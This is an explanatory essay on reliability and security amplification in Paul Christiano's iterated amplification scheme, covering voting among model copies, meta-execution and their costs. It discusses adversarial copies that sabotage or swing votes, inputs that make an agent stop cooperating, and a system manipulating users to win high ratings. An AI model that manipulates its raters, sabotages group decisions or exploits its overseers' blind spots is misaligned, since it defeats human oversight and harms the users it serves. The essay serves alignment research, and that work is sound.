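# Reliability and security amplification in iterated amplification, and what they cost

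## What iterated amplification is, and how its errors and costs arise

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot perform or judge unaided. Paul Christiano developed the idea in a series of essays from 2016 onward and published the first experiments on it while working at OpenAI. A weak but fast model answers many small questions, and a person combines its answers into a better answer to a large question. A new model trains on these better answers until it can give them directly. It then replaces the old model, and the process repeats.

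Training a model requires a signal that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, and iterated amplification is meant for tasks where that signal is hard to get. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that a program can supply the signal for a game of Go and a person can supply it for labelling images, but nobody can supply it promptly for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. For tasks like these, developers tend to substitute something measurable that correlates with what they want, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that optimizes reported satisfaction hard enough may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

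### The loop

The first half of the loop is amplification: many calls to a fast, weak agent produce one slower, better answer. A call here means one query to one copy of the model, and it is a convenient unit for counting costs. The second half is distillation, in which a single model trains to reproduce the amplified answer in one call. Take a question about economic history, which a person with access to a weak model might split up like this:

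- Did the stock market crash of 1929 help to cause the Great Depression?
  - When did the crash happen?
  - When did industrial production begin to fall?
  - How could falling share prices reduce production?
    - Did households that lost money on shares spend less?
    - Did banks that lost money on shares lend less?

Suppose the model can so far answer only the short factual questions, the two about dates and the two at the bottom. In the first round, the person takes the question of how falling share prices could reduce production, asks two copies of the model the two bottom questions, and uses their replies to write an answer. The model trains on that answer and many others like it until it can answer a question of that size in one call. In the second round, the person starts from the top question and makes three calls. One of them answers the share-price question, which took two calls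 and some human judgement in the first round. After more training, the model can answer the top question in one call too.

Each round of training works through only one level of the tree and relies on the previous round's training for everything below it. If every question has ten subquestions, a model after five rounds would stand in for a tree with 100,000 questions at the bottom, although no round used more than ten calls per question. Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that unlimited training would converge on an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. Real training stops well short of that, and the trained model need not follow the tree. Christiano and colleagues treat the decomposition as a way to generate training answers, which the model may then learn to produce in a quite different way.

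Their implementation runs the two halves side by side instead of in strict rounds. Four processes go on at once:

1. A human answers sampled questions with the model's help, and the system records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the human's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining subanswers.
3. The imitator and the main model together answer a much larger supply of questions.
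4. The main model trains on the results.

At the start, the main model's answers are random, so it can learn only from questions the human can answer alone. Once it has learned to answer those, the human can answer slightly harder questions with its help.

Iterated amplification resembles AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, in which a neural network guides a search over possible moves and then trains to predict what the search chose. The rules of a board game determine who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside check. Its only standard for a good answer comes from how the person divides questions and combines the replies, so the next model learns to reproduce bad answers that get into the training data.

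Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network and applying a permutation repeatedly. Models trained this way learned the problems almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. This is evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside objective. A hand-written program played the human's part, however, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

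### How errors multiply

Suppose each call fails one time in a hundred, failures are independent, and any single failure spoils the combined answer. Ten calls all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the group fails about 9.6% of the time, nearly ten times as often as one call. More generally, if *n* calls each fail with probability ε, the group fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to *n*ε when ε is small.

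One round of this might be tolerable. But distillation trains the next model on the group's answers, and if that model inherits their failure rate, the next round starts from 9.6% instead of 1%. A group of ten calls then fails 63% of the time, and after a third round the rate is 99.996%. A much better starting model only postpones the problem. If the first model fails once in a million calls, the failure rate reaches about 1% after four rounds, and failure is nearly certain after three more.

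The ten-copy sum assumes that one failure spoils everything, which fits a copy that has stopped trying to help much better than it fits an ordinary mistake. A copy that gives the wrong year for the crash may do no harm, or the person combining the answers may notice that the dates don't fit. Christiano is concerned with the first kind of failure, and he calls a copy that is still trying to help "corrigible". In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the term broadly for an agent that helps its users find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. *Universality and security amplification* gives a simpler working version for a system that only converses: the agent is honest with the person at the other end, volunteers useful information and follows instructions. A corrigible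 agent can still get its facts wrong. One that has stopped being corrigible can pick whichever answer does the most damage, and if it is near the top of the tree, it also decides how the other copies' answers fit together.

Corrigibility also helps provide a reasonably sharp line between failing and not failing, without which adding up probabilities of failure makes no sense. If an agent's aims could drift gradually away from its users' aims, every copy would be slightly wrong and there would be no separate failures to count. Christiano argues that corrigible agents correct small drifts. An agent that is slightly mistaken about what its users want still knows that they would like it to understand them better, so it helps to correct the mistake. Only a disturbance large enough to break that disposition counts as a failure. Christiano first made this argument about "benign" agents, which act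 in accordance with their users' preferences, and later decided that he should have been arguing for corrigibility.

This picture is only plausible, and Christiano himself called the argument "not at all formal". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, doubts that corrigibility learned from examples would last. As Christiano reports in *Corrigibility*, Yudkowsky worries that a system that looks corrigible while it is weaker than people could behave in unforeseen ways once it is stronger. Christiano rejects that argument because he thinks corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a principle the agent consults and might reinterpret. But he grants that a learned disposition can fail like anything else a model learns. The scheme therefore can't rely on corrigibility to protect against unreliable copies, and needs some other way to keep the failure rate down.

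### Random failures and attacks

How to keep the failure rate down depends on why the copies fail. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses himself as the example. Suppose many copies of him are working on a problem, and on one day in a million a copy feels an irresistible urge to cause destruction. The urges occur independently, so a large group will rarely contain more than one saboteur at a time, and the others can outvote it. If instead some clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the project, showing it to ten copies would produce ten saboteurs, and voting among them would not help.

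He calls the second kind of input an attack, which he defines as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. An attack in this sense doesn't require an attacker, because a long computation that generates its own subquestions could produce one by accident.

A single measured failure rate doesn't show whether a model fails at random or always on the same questions. Suppose one model fails on any question with probability 1%, while another always fails on a particular 1% of questions and answers the rest correctly. On a test of 10,000 questions, both would fail about 100 times. If each model retried the questions it failed, the first would get about 99 of the 100 right and the second would get none. Redundancy therefore helps only the first model. The two still do equally badly in the ten-copy example, because ten different subquestions give the second model ten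 chances of getting one it always fails.

Christiano proposed a separate fix for each problem. Reliability amplification reduces random failures by having several copies discuss and vote, so that the group fails less often than its members. Security amplification protects against attacks by organizing the work so that bad inputs are harder to find. His candidate procedure for this, meta-execution, shows each copy only a small piece of the problem. Neither method replaces the other, because voting doesn't help when every voter has read the same corrupting argument, and a copy that sees only a harmless fragment can still fail at random.

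The boundary between the two kinds of failure is less clear in practice than in the definitions. A random failure can turn into an attack, because other copies read what a failed copy writes, and if it finds an argument that corrupts them, the failure spreads. Random failures are also harder to define for trained models than for people. A person may have a bad day for reasons unrelated to the question, but two copies of the same network given the same input differ only in the random choices the system makes while generating text. Many of their errors may therefore come from the input. How a real model's errors divide between the two kinds is an empirical question, and it matters because voting can remove only errors that the copies don't share.

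The group can also go wrong while every member behaves well. Christiano's example is a pair of subquestions, "What does the user want?" followed by "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each looks harmless, but together they produce a plan optimised for whatever approximate account of the user's values the first copy wrote down, and the user has no chance to object. Extra copies don't prevent this, because no individual copy has failed. Christiano thinks the person who splits up the questions would have to understand this danger and avoid it, which he expected to take theoretical progress as well as good sense.

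### What the extra calls cost

Overhead means whatever a safer scheme needs beyond direct training, whether extra calls, computation or human time. Some of it arises once, while developers train the model, and some arises every time somebody uses the finished product. The two amounts can differ enormously. Suppose a developer trains on a million questions in a round, with ten calls for each, and the finished model then answers a billion questions from the public. Amplification uses ten million calls in training. If distillation works, each of the billion answers takes one call, the same as for a model trained directly. If the developer skipped distillation and ran the ten-call procedure for every question, those answers would take ten billion calls instead of one billion.

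Running every call three times so that the copies can vote would raise the number of training calls in this example from ten million to thirty million, which is still small next to a billion. But if distillation can't pass on the added reliability and security along with the answers, the developer has to keep the redundancy running in the product. That would at least triple the computation needed for every answer for as long as the product is on sale.

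Christiano and colleagues give early figures for the basic loop, without either repair, on toy problems. It needed modestly more training steps than ordinary training and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate its own training answers. But it needed only tens of thousands of expert examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. This is encouraging because human time would otherwise be the scarcest resource, though the experts in these experiments were short programs and the numbers for messy real questions could be very different.

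Christiano wants an aligned system to be competitive, which *Desiderata for AI alignment* defines as being just as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. He also sets a target for how the overhead should shrink as systems grow more powerful. He says avoiding unsafe AI is easy, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much one has to give up. Hubinger makes a similar point about the proposal to "do nothing", which creates no danger itself but doesn't reduce the danger from other people's systems. A company that adopts an expensive safe method while its rivals train directly will tend to have a product that is weaker, later or more expensive. Its customers can go elsewhere, and the systems in wide use will be the ones trained without the precautions.

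Hubinger distinguishes training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Iterated amplification could be competitive in training but not in performance. If some problems can be solved only by a flash of insight that no tree of small questions can reproduce, the trained model will lack that insight too, even if each call takes little compute. Breaking questions into smaller pieces for security presumably makes this more likely.

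People differ on how much it matters to match direct training. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he cares more than MIRI does about aligned systems being competitive with unaligned ones. Hubinger's wording is already more lenient than Christiano's, because it lets a developer use a lead for safety. Under it, a team could accept a scheme that adds six months to training if it were a year ahead of its rivals, but not if it were level with them. Binding rules that applied to every developer would loosen the requirement further, since nobody could gain by leaving out the extra calls.

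## The argument for reliability by deliberation and voting

Redundant calls need to lower the failure rate by at least as much as combining copies raises it. In an October 2016 essay, Christiano explained how this might work by analogy with ordinary computing. A large computation will almost certainly have some errors, but engineers can make it as reliable as they like by running each step several times and taking the majority result. He hoped that a long deliberation among copies of an agent could correct the agent's errors in a similar way. The copies would have to argue as well as vote, because their questions may have several good answers.

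### What it means to fail rarely

Christiano treats the agent as a distribution over policies, where a policy is a rule for responding to whatever the agent observes. Running a copy means drawing one policy at random from this distribution. The distribution is "ε-close" to benign if some benign distribution is within ε of it in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. So if policies drawn from the benign distribution never delete a user's files and ε is 1%, a copy of the real agent has at most a 1% chance of deleting them.

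One can picture this as a mixture in which the draw gives an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The definition doesn't limit how bad the adversarial policy can be, so the scheme has to handle a saboteur that argues for its own proposals as well as a copy that makes mistakes.

Given such an agent A, the goal of reliability amplification is to build a group A⁺ that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε. If A answers in a second, the group might have a day, and it can use any number of copies of A and any other resources the developer has. The policy must be of similar capability because an agent that refused every request would rarely do harm but wouldn't be useful.

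### Three copies and a vote

To make a single decision, the group draws three copies from A, lets them talk for a while, and asks each to propose an action. The copies then hold an approval vote, in which each may approve as many proposals as it likes. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If ε is 1% and the draws are independent, 10,000 such groups would divide roughly like this:

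| Bad copies in the group | Number of groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,703 | A good action |
| One | 294 | Depends on the vote |
| Two or three | 3 | Assume a bad action |

When all three copies are aligned, any proposal they choose is fine. When two are adversarial, Christiano accepts that the group will fail, but this has probability on the order of ε², which is small enough to ignore. Groups with exactly one adversarial copy are about a hundred times as common, so whether the scheme works depends on them.

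If the group picked a proposal at random whenever one copy was bad, the bad proposal would win in a third of the 294 groups, or 98 of them. The 3 hopeless groups would bring the total to 101 failures in 10,000. A single copy would fail 100 times, so the extra calls would not improve reliability. If the aligned copies always spotted the bad proposal, only the 3 hopeless groups would fail. If they missed it one time in ten, the group would fail about 32 times, roughly a third as often as a single copy.

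The aligned copies need to be able to tell both aligned proposals from the bad one. If each approves both aligned proposals and rejects the bad one, the aligned proposals get at least two approvals each and the bad one gets only its author's. If each can judge only its own proposal and approves nothing else, all three tie and the bad one wins a third of the time. A saboteur that persuades one aligned copy to approve its proposal can also produce a three-way tie, and one that persuades both can win outright.

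Christiano assumes only that aligned copies do somewhat better than chance at recognising each other, or at recognising good actions. Any non-negligible advantage lowers the failure rate, and repeating the procedure can lower it further. In the one-in-ten example, a developer could treat each group of three as a single voter in a larger group of three. This would lower the failure rate from 0.32% to about 0.10% if the voters stayed equally good at spotting bad proposals, but each such layer triples the number of calls.

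Letting the copies talk helps the aligned ones find flaws in a proposal, but it also lets a saboteur try to persuade them. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) describes a more recent scheme for language models that leaves out discussion. A model generates an answer, and several identical checkers independently vote to approve or reject it. If too many reject it, the model tries again. The checkers work separately partly to avoid "group think", and the method chooses its settings to reach a target failure rate at the lowest cost. The checkers differ only through the randomness in their output, so the scheme relies on errors that vary from one run to the next. It also prevents one checker from pointing out a problem that another has missed.

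### Decisions that follow one another

Most useful work takes more than one decision. If the copies vote on every action, the first vote can make the group depend on one copy. Suppose three copies have to move a company's records into a new database. One would move them table by table, another would run the old and new systems side by side for a month, and the third would write a converter and switch over in one night. All three plans are good, but each starts with a different action. The reasons for the winning action are in one copy's plan, and the other two copies can't follow through without that plan. If the chosen copy then fails, the group is no better off than if it had used that copy alone.

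A similar question came up with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, which consisted of a population of agents with different strategies. In *Alignment Newsletter #43*, a digest of alignment research, Shah (2019) wondered whether DeepMind chose one agent for a whole game or chose again at every moment. He expected the former, since switching could let one agent's action ruin another's long-term plan. A reader replied that in the demonstration matches each of five agents had played one whole game. Keeping to one agent preserves the plan but gives no protection if that agent fails, and that protection is the reason for having three copies.

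Christiano's way around this is a consensus state. The copies must be able to develop a shared version of any private plan or understanding that one copy could form, and the shared version must serve the same purpose. If one copy then failed, the others could use the shared version to continue intelligently. He would also accept a weaker arrangement in which only pairs of copies can build such a state, as long as the third copy can judge between them if one fails later.

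In the database example, it seems feasible for the copies to agree to move the records table by table and to write down the order, the checks to run after each table, and the reasons for both. It is harder to see how copies would share a negotiator's feel for what the other side will accept, because even the copy that has it may be unable to put it into words. Christiano describes a consensus state as a property the scheme depends on, but he gives no procedure for building one.

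He implemented the approval vote in ALBA, his earlier version of iterated amplification, where it runs directly before the step that combines copies into a larger tree. He reported that this moved one issue from his "FIXME: will fail" column to "TODO: needs improvement".

### Why ordinary redundancy doesn't carry over

An engineer who wants a dependable result from an unreliable computer can run the calculation three times and take the majority answer. This triples the computation and reduces the error rate from ε to about 3ε². Christiano thinks reliability amplification is considerably more subtle, and that a formal version of the problem as he stated it would be impossible to solve without further assumptions.

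One of these assumptions is that good copies can agree. Ordinary majority voting relies on every uncorrupted copy reaching the same right answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and 1 bad one, and each copy picks one at random. Three copies will give three different answers 97% of the time. More copies don't help, because among 10,000 copies every answer, including the bad one, would turn up about 100 times. If a copy with one good answer can't recognise any of the others as good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%.

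Approval voting avoids this problem only if the copies can recognise good answers that they didn't think of themselves. Recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one, as with checking a proof. But on a question of economic policy, two sensible advisers may each think the other's proposal is a mistake, and a saboteur can exploit their disagreement.

The copies' abilities also have to be roughly balanced. Christiano's extreme case is an agent that is usually a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence. Two humans deliberating with a superintelligence will probably reach the decision it wants, even though they can outvote it. Smaller advantages are harmful too. Drawing three copies instead of one makes it nearly three times as likely that a bad copy takes part, and even if its own proposal never wins, its vote can decide between the two aligned proposals. The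 other copies can counteract this by favouring the better proposal if the bad copy is no smarter than they are, but a much smarter one can back the proposal with a flaw they can't see.

This could cancel much of the benefit of voting. Suppose 1% of aligned proposals contain such a hidden flaw. A saboteur that can see the flaws and swing the vote can get a flawed plan chosen whenever either proposal has one, so the group picks a flawed plan almost 2% of the time instead of 1%. About 3% of groups have a lone saboteur, so this adds roughly 3 failures per 10,000, about as many as remained after the ideal vote.

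Using copies of one model helps because they start with equal abilities. But a saboteur has an easier task than an aligned copy, because it only has to make a bad plan look good, while the aligned copy has to find a good one.

The other difference from ordinary redundancy is that deliberation takes time away from each copy's own thinking. Running a calculation three times doesn't make any of the runs worse, but in Christiano's scheme each copy has to argue about actions and criticise the others' choices as well as think about its own. If each copy has an hour and spends twenty minutes on discussion, the group chooses among three proposals that each had forty minutes of thought, whereas a single copy could have spent the full hour on one. Christiano was not sure that anything could offset this. So reliability amplification reduces capability as well as requiring extra calls.

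### When capability and reliability can grow together

The amplification step that lets a group answer harder questions has the opposite effect: it raises capability and lowers reliability. Iterated amplification makes progress only if some combination of the two steps raises capability without raising the failure rate. Christiano's condition for this uses four quantities:

- Δ′ is the capability gained in one capability step.
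- R′ is the factor by which that step multiplies the error rate.
- Δ is the capability lost in one reliability step.
- R is the factor by which that step divides the error rate.

Suppose a developer takes *m* capability steps and *k* reliability steps. Capability changes by *m*Δ′ − *k*Δ, and the error rate changes by a factor of R′ᵐ/Rᵏ. The error rate ends where it began if *k* = *m* log R′ / log R. With that many reliability steps, capability rises overall only if Δ′ is greater than Δ log R′ / log R. Dividing both sides by log R′ gives the condition:

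Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

If the logarithms are base 10, the left side is the capability gained for each tenfold increase in errors, and the right side is the capability lost for each tenfold reduction.

Say a capability step gains 2 units and multiplies the error rate by 10, while a reliability step loses 1 unit and divides the error rate by 100. The condition becomes 2/1 > 1/2, which holds comfortably. An agent that starts with an error rate of 0.01% reaches 0.1% after one capability step and 1% after a second, and one reliability step brings it back to 0.01%. The agent has gained 4 units and lost 1, so it is 3 units more capable and just as reliable as when it started.

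If a reliability step only halved the error rate, the right side would be about 3.3 and the scheme would lose more than it gained. Offsetting three capability steps would take ten reliability steps, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the developer would gain 6 units and lose 10.

Much therefore depends on R. In the ideal vote, where a group fails only if it has at least two bad copies, R is about 1/(3ε), so each vote helps more as the agent becomes more reliable. Christiano thinks the scheme is almost guaranteed to work in that case if ε starts small enough. Some fixed number of capability steps will more than restore the capability lost in a vote, and those steps together multiply the error rate by a fixed factor. If the agent is reliable enough, the vote reduces the error rate by a larger factor.

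Suppose, for example, that five capability steps more than recover the lost capability but multiply errors by 100,000. An agent that fails once in a million would fail 3 times in a trillion after an ideal vote, and 3 times in ten million after the five steps, so it would be both more capable and more reliable than before. An agent that fails once in 10,000 would fail 30 times in 10,000 after the same process.

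Christiano doesn't expect the ideal case to be typical. Aligned copies will sometimes fail to reach a consensus or detect a bad proposal, so the vote will divide the error rate by a roughly constant factor, however small ε becomes. If a lone saboteur succeeds one time in ten, that factor is a little over 3. With the gains and losses in the worked example, the break-even value of R is about 3.2, so the developer would roughly break even. The reliability of the human and of the learning procedure also limits how far the failure rate can fall.

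A developer could instead look for a way of combining copies that doesn't reduce reliability, but Christiano argues that this would be strictly harder than repairing the damage afterwards. How much repair is necessary depends on the method of distillation. If the new model learns by imitating the group, it inherits the group's failures, and he considers reliability amplification "completely necessary". Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to choose actions that the overseer scores highly, is less sensitive to these failures. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time. Those failures can shift an action's average score by at most 0.01, so a disastrous action still scores far below a good one. However, a model that hasn't learned perfectly will sometimes choose badly, and combining many copies of it will make such mistakes more frequent.

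Christiano called his condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing" and did not estimate the four quantities. The condition also treats capability as a single number, although he acknowledges in his work on security that "more capable" is ambiguous. Deliberation might reduce capability only a little on questions of fact but a lot on work that needs long concentration, so the same vote could satisfy the condition for one kind of task and fail it for another.

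### Questions on which most copies fail

When the essay reappeared in early 2019 as part of a series on iterated amplification, a reader objected that the argument seems to assume a small chance of failure on every input, and that voting makes matters worse on questions where the agent is very likely to fail. If each copy fails on a question independently with probability *p*, at least two out of three fail with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Voting among three copies therefore reduces a 10% failure rate to 2.8%, leaves 50% unchanged and raises 90% to 97.2%.

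A few such questions can cancel almost all the benefit of voting. A model that fails 90% of the time on one question in a hundred and 0.1% of the time on the rest has an overall failure rate of about 1%. Voting in threes removes nearly all the failures on ordinary questions, but the overall rate only falls to 0.97%. Almost all the remaining failures come from that one question in a hundred, and an adversary who found such questions could cause a failure almost at will.

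Christiano replied that a benign policy has to be benign for all inputs. In his definition, the group draws a policy at random, and ε is the probability that this policy fails on at least one question. If every copy fails on some particular question, the agent's ε is 100%, even if nobody ever asks that question. The argument for voting was not meant to cover such an agent. Security amplification is meant to make these inputs harder to find.

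The reply answers the objection, but it also narrows what the argument covers. The reader also asked where the random failures would come from, since one would expect a copy to stop being corrigible in response to something it had read. If the starting agent is safe on every input it can receive, there should be no failures left to vote away. Shah, who summarised the essays as they came out, gave no opinion on the security essay, writing that his confusion about reliability amplification still applied.

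Another comment made the related point that three identical agents don't make a useful group. Whether this applies depends on what the distribution over policies describes. If it describes the different models that a training run could have produced, a developer who trains one model has made a single draw, and its copies are either all good or all bad. If it describes the random choices that one model makes while generating text, every call is a new draw, and voting can work, but only against failures that depend on those choices. Christiano moves freely between distributions and single policies. This is harmless in the mathematics but hides a practical difference, because getting independent draws of the first kind would mean training several models.

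Reliability amplification would presumably be unnecessary if other methods of preventing worst-case failures worked perfectly, but they are far from perfect. Shah considered three of them and thought it would be hard to get guarantees from any. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains it not to, will probably miss some. Formal verification needs a specification of good behaviour that nobody knows how to write. Inspecting a model's internal workings tends to remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. Voting could catch some of what these methods miss, but not a failure that a particular input always causes.

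Christiano's work on security offers a more promising answer, in which the copies introduce randomness on purpose. In one version, described by Shah, a copy that needs to ask a subquestion writes it in many different ways and picks one at random. Suppose the original wording would make every copy fail, but only one of twenty possible wordings has this effect. Each copy now fails with probability 5%, and the chance that at least two out of three fail is about 0.7%. Security amplification then only has to prevent attacks that succeed with significant probability, and Christiano hopes that reliability amplification can drive the remaining probability towards zero. For this to work, the copies must choose their wordings separately, and a copy that has met the harmful wording must not repeat it to the others during the discussion.

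## The argument for security by limiting what each query contains

Voting can't remove a failure that every copy shares, so meta-execution ensures that no single copy reads the whole input. Christiano hopes that an attacker who controls the whole input will then have much less control over what any one copy sees.

He measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. The share of random inputs that cause bad behaviour is less informative, because an attacker searches for such inputs deliberately, and a training process that optimises hard for human approval in effect does the same. Each round of security amplification should multiply the difficulty. If it doubles every time, an attack that takes a day to find at first will take almost three years to find after ten rounds, compared with eleven days if each round only adds a day's work.

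Christiano wants to remove weaknesses that originate in humans. People respond badly to threats, tricks and confusing software, and a model that learns to imitate a person or earn a person's approval inherits those reactions. His method doesn't address weaknesses that the training process introduces. It also has to start with a fairly secure agent, since nothing can be done for one that fails on a good share of random inputs.

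### How meta-execution works

The basic object in meta-execution is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to copies of the agent. A copy might see the question "Does the lease in [red] let the tenant in [blue] keep a dog?" without seeing a word of the lease. It can then do four things:

- follow a pointer and look at the message behind it;
- create a new copy and receive a pointer to it;
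- send a message, which may contain pointers, to another copy and see the reply;
- finish by writing a reply, which goes to whoever asked the question.

In this example, the copy could ask a helper which clause of [red] deals with animals and get the reply "The clause is [green]". It could then ask another helper whether [green] forbids dogs, learn that it doesn't, and answer the original question without having read the lease or the clause. Some helper eventually has to open the clause, but it can divide the clause up in the same way.

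The system can print its answer without any copy reading all of it. It asks for the first character, then for the remaining text, and so on. If a copy's reply is hard to interpret, the system can break the question down until only yes-or-no questions remain.

Messages never change once written. If a copy asks for the list in [purple] to be sorted, it gets back "The sorted version is [black]", and [purple] still points to the unsorted list. Copies don't change either. When a copy answers a question, the system keeps the original, which has no memory of the exchange, and adds a new version that remembers it. Christiano chose this design because if copies could alter shared messages, each would need to know who else was relying on those messages. Since they can't, a copy only has to judge which reply would be accurate and helpful. This also limits the damage from a corrupted copy, which can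 mislead whoever reads its reply but can't rewrite the question or the earlier version of itself.

The first copy starts with a budget of perhaps a billion operations, which limits the total work however large the tree of questions grows. Looking at or sending a message uses one operation. A copy that asks a question must also give the recipient part of its own budget, and the recipient may return what it doesn't use. For example, if a copy with 1,000 operations sends a question along with 300 of them, and the recipient uses 120 and returns 180, the sender has 879 left, because sending the question used one. A copy that runs out must reply at once, but its reply can be an error message that asks for more operations and explains why.

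### A magic phrase

Christiano's simplest test case is an agent that fails whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". To make the problem harder, he supposes that the agent also fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. An agent that reads one letter at a time might get as far as "not playing so", guess the rest, and fail.

Suppose the input is "Anna is not playing solitaire". The copy that receives it sees only "the string with list of characters [x]". Other copies group the characters into words to form "the sentence with list of words [x]", where each word is represented by a copy that has seen that word and can answer questions about it. Further questions turn the sentence into an assertion that [x] has the property [y]. The pointer [y] leads to "does not satisfy the property [z]", [z] leads to "is currently performing action [w]", and [w] leads to solitaire. The system now has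 a usable representation of the sentence's meaning, although no copy has read the words together.

The phrase could still turn up later, for instance if one copy summarises the sentence for another. The copies can't ban it, because they don't know that it is dangerous. A more capable system might discover the weakness and guard against it, but Christiano wants a defence that works even if nobody finds the weakness, since the attacker may be cleverer than the defenders. He relies on the copies to vary their wording at random. An attacker who previously only had to write the phrase must now create a situation in which the copies are likely to write it themselves despite this variation.

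This seems much harder for a rare phrase. If the agent failed on a common phrase like "one more", the phrase would often come up by chance, and Christiano accepts that meta-execution probably couldn't help.

### Arguments that persuade too well

Splitting up sentences doesn't protect against a bad argument, which can be just as persuasive in different words. Someone still has to judge whether the argument is sound, and Christiano proposes dividing that judgment too. A copy would decide how to handle the question "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" without opening all three pointers and asking itself whether the argument feels right.

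He believed that people can find procedures of this kind that are at least slightly abstract and more accurate than intuition, but he considered this largely an empirical question. Researchers can study it by having people play the copies, and some later did. He thought it much more likely that arguments could not be evaluated in pieces than that evaluating them this way would fail to improve security.

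He judges whether an argument is unreasonably persuasive by asking whether someone who fully understood how it persuaded them would still think it should have. A customer who learns that they agreed to a purchase only because the seller repeated the offer forty times probably wouldn't think they should have been persuaded. So a person who finds an argument convincing can review a record of the steps they took to evaluate it and ask whether those steps justify the conclusion.

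If the record looks fine but the conclusion is wrong, one of the steps may have been faulty, and further rounds can divide that step into smaller ones. An argument that also misleads the person about the record is harder to handle. The argument convinces them, the record of their evaluation convinces them, and so does the record of each further evaluation, without end. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If an attacker could find one with a year's work, the system would never take more than a year's work to attack, no matter how many rounds were added.

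He couldn't construct a plausible example, and he suspects that an argument which passed every such review might be convincing for reasons the person really endorses. That is only mildly reassuring, because the attacker he has in mind is more intelligent than a person and might succeed where he failed. All the levels of review also use the same human judgement, so a bias in how someone reads arguments could also affect how they review their own reading of them.

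Division also has to stop at some point, and a person may answer some of the remaining questions by intuition within twenty seconds without being able to explain how. For these, Christiano suggests three precautions, each of which adds calls: asking about many variants with the details changed, looking for reasons why intuition might be unreliable on the subject, and treating the answer as one piece of evidence among several.

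### Why a piece should be simpler than the whole

*Universality and security amplification* turns the hope into a rough piece of mathematics. Christiano imagines picking a question at random by some strategy that isn't actively malicious. He might type random characters, think of an event in his life and ask about it, or repeatedly halve the space of possible questions by flipping a coin. Half the time, he picks a random question and then takes a random subquestion that comes up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

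k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10, using logarithms to base 2, and a question with one more unit of complexity is half as likely to come up.

Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy, and k₀ the complexity below which questions are too simple to divide. Christiano hopes that kₐ is greater than k₀. If so, and if dividing a question always gives simpler ones, a group can break any dangerous question down until every piece is safe. The simplest attack on the group must then have a complexity greater than kₐ. Repeatedly building groups out of such groups would raise this complexity further, until no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

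The argument needs subquestions to be simpler than the questions they come from, which isn't true automatically. Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?" It could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?", and every possible parent adds to the probability of picking it. If each parent question has N subquestions, the probability of a subquestion Q′ is

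µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum is over all its possible parents Qᵢ. The 2 is there because the process picks a subquestion only half the time.

With 16 subquestions per parent, 2N is 32. Suppose Q′ has 64 possible parents, each with a complexity of 30. Their probabilities add up to 2⁻²⁴, and dividing by 32 leaves 2⁻²⁹, so Q′ has a complexity below 29 and is simpler than any of its parents. With 32 parents, the formula guarantees only that Q′ is no more complex than they are. With a single parent, it allows a complexity of up to 35. A subquestion must therefore discard about 5 bits of information (2⁵ is 32), so that it could have come from any of at least 32 equally likely parents. "When did [a] happen?" does this well, whereas "When did the crash that helped to cause the Great Depression happen?" reveals its parent.

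Choosing the wording at random also helps. Christiano defines the complexity of a random choice among questions as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)), where η(Q) is the probability that the copy asks Q. If a copy picks evenly among 1,024 wordings that each have a complexity of 40, the complexity of its choice is only 30. An attacker who wanted one particular wording would have to supply the missing 10 bits of influence.

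Christiano is sure this isn't the right definition and expects someone can improve on it. He thinks a good one would need the network of questions and subquestions to be a "small set expander", in which every small group of questions has many links to questions outside it. Otherwise, there could be a small family of questions whose subquestions all have their parents in that family, and dividing them would never make them simpler. Nobody has shown that real questions form such a network, so the mathematics describes what would have to be true but gives little reason to think it is.

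### How narrow the window has to be

Christiano also guessed how many simple questions a careful person could face without meeting an attack. Someone working full time who generated a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He suspects that even slightly selective searchers would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a year's work by those ten people might be as informative as testing 20 million to 2 billion random questions. On this basis he felt "pretty safe" about 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" about 10³⁰, but he didn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

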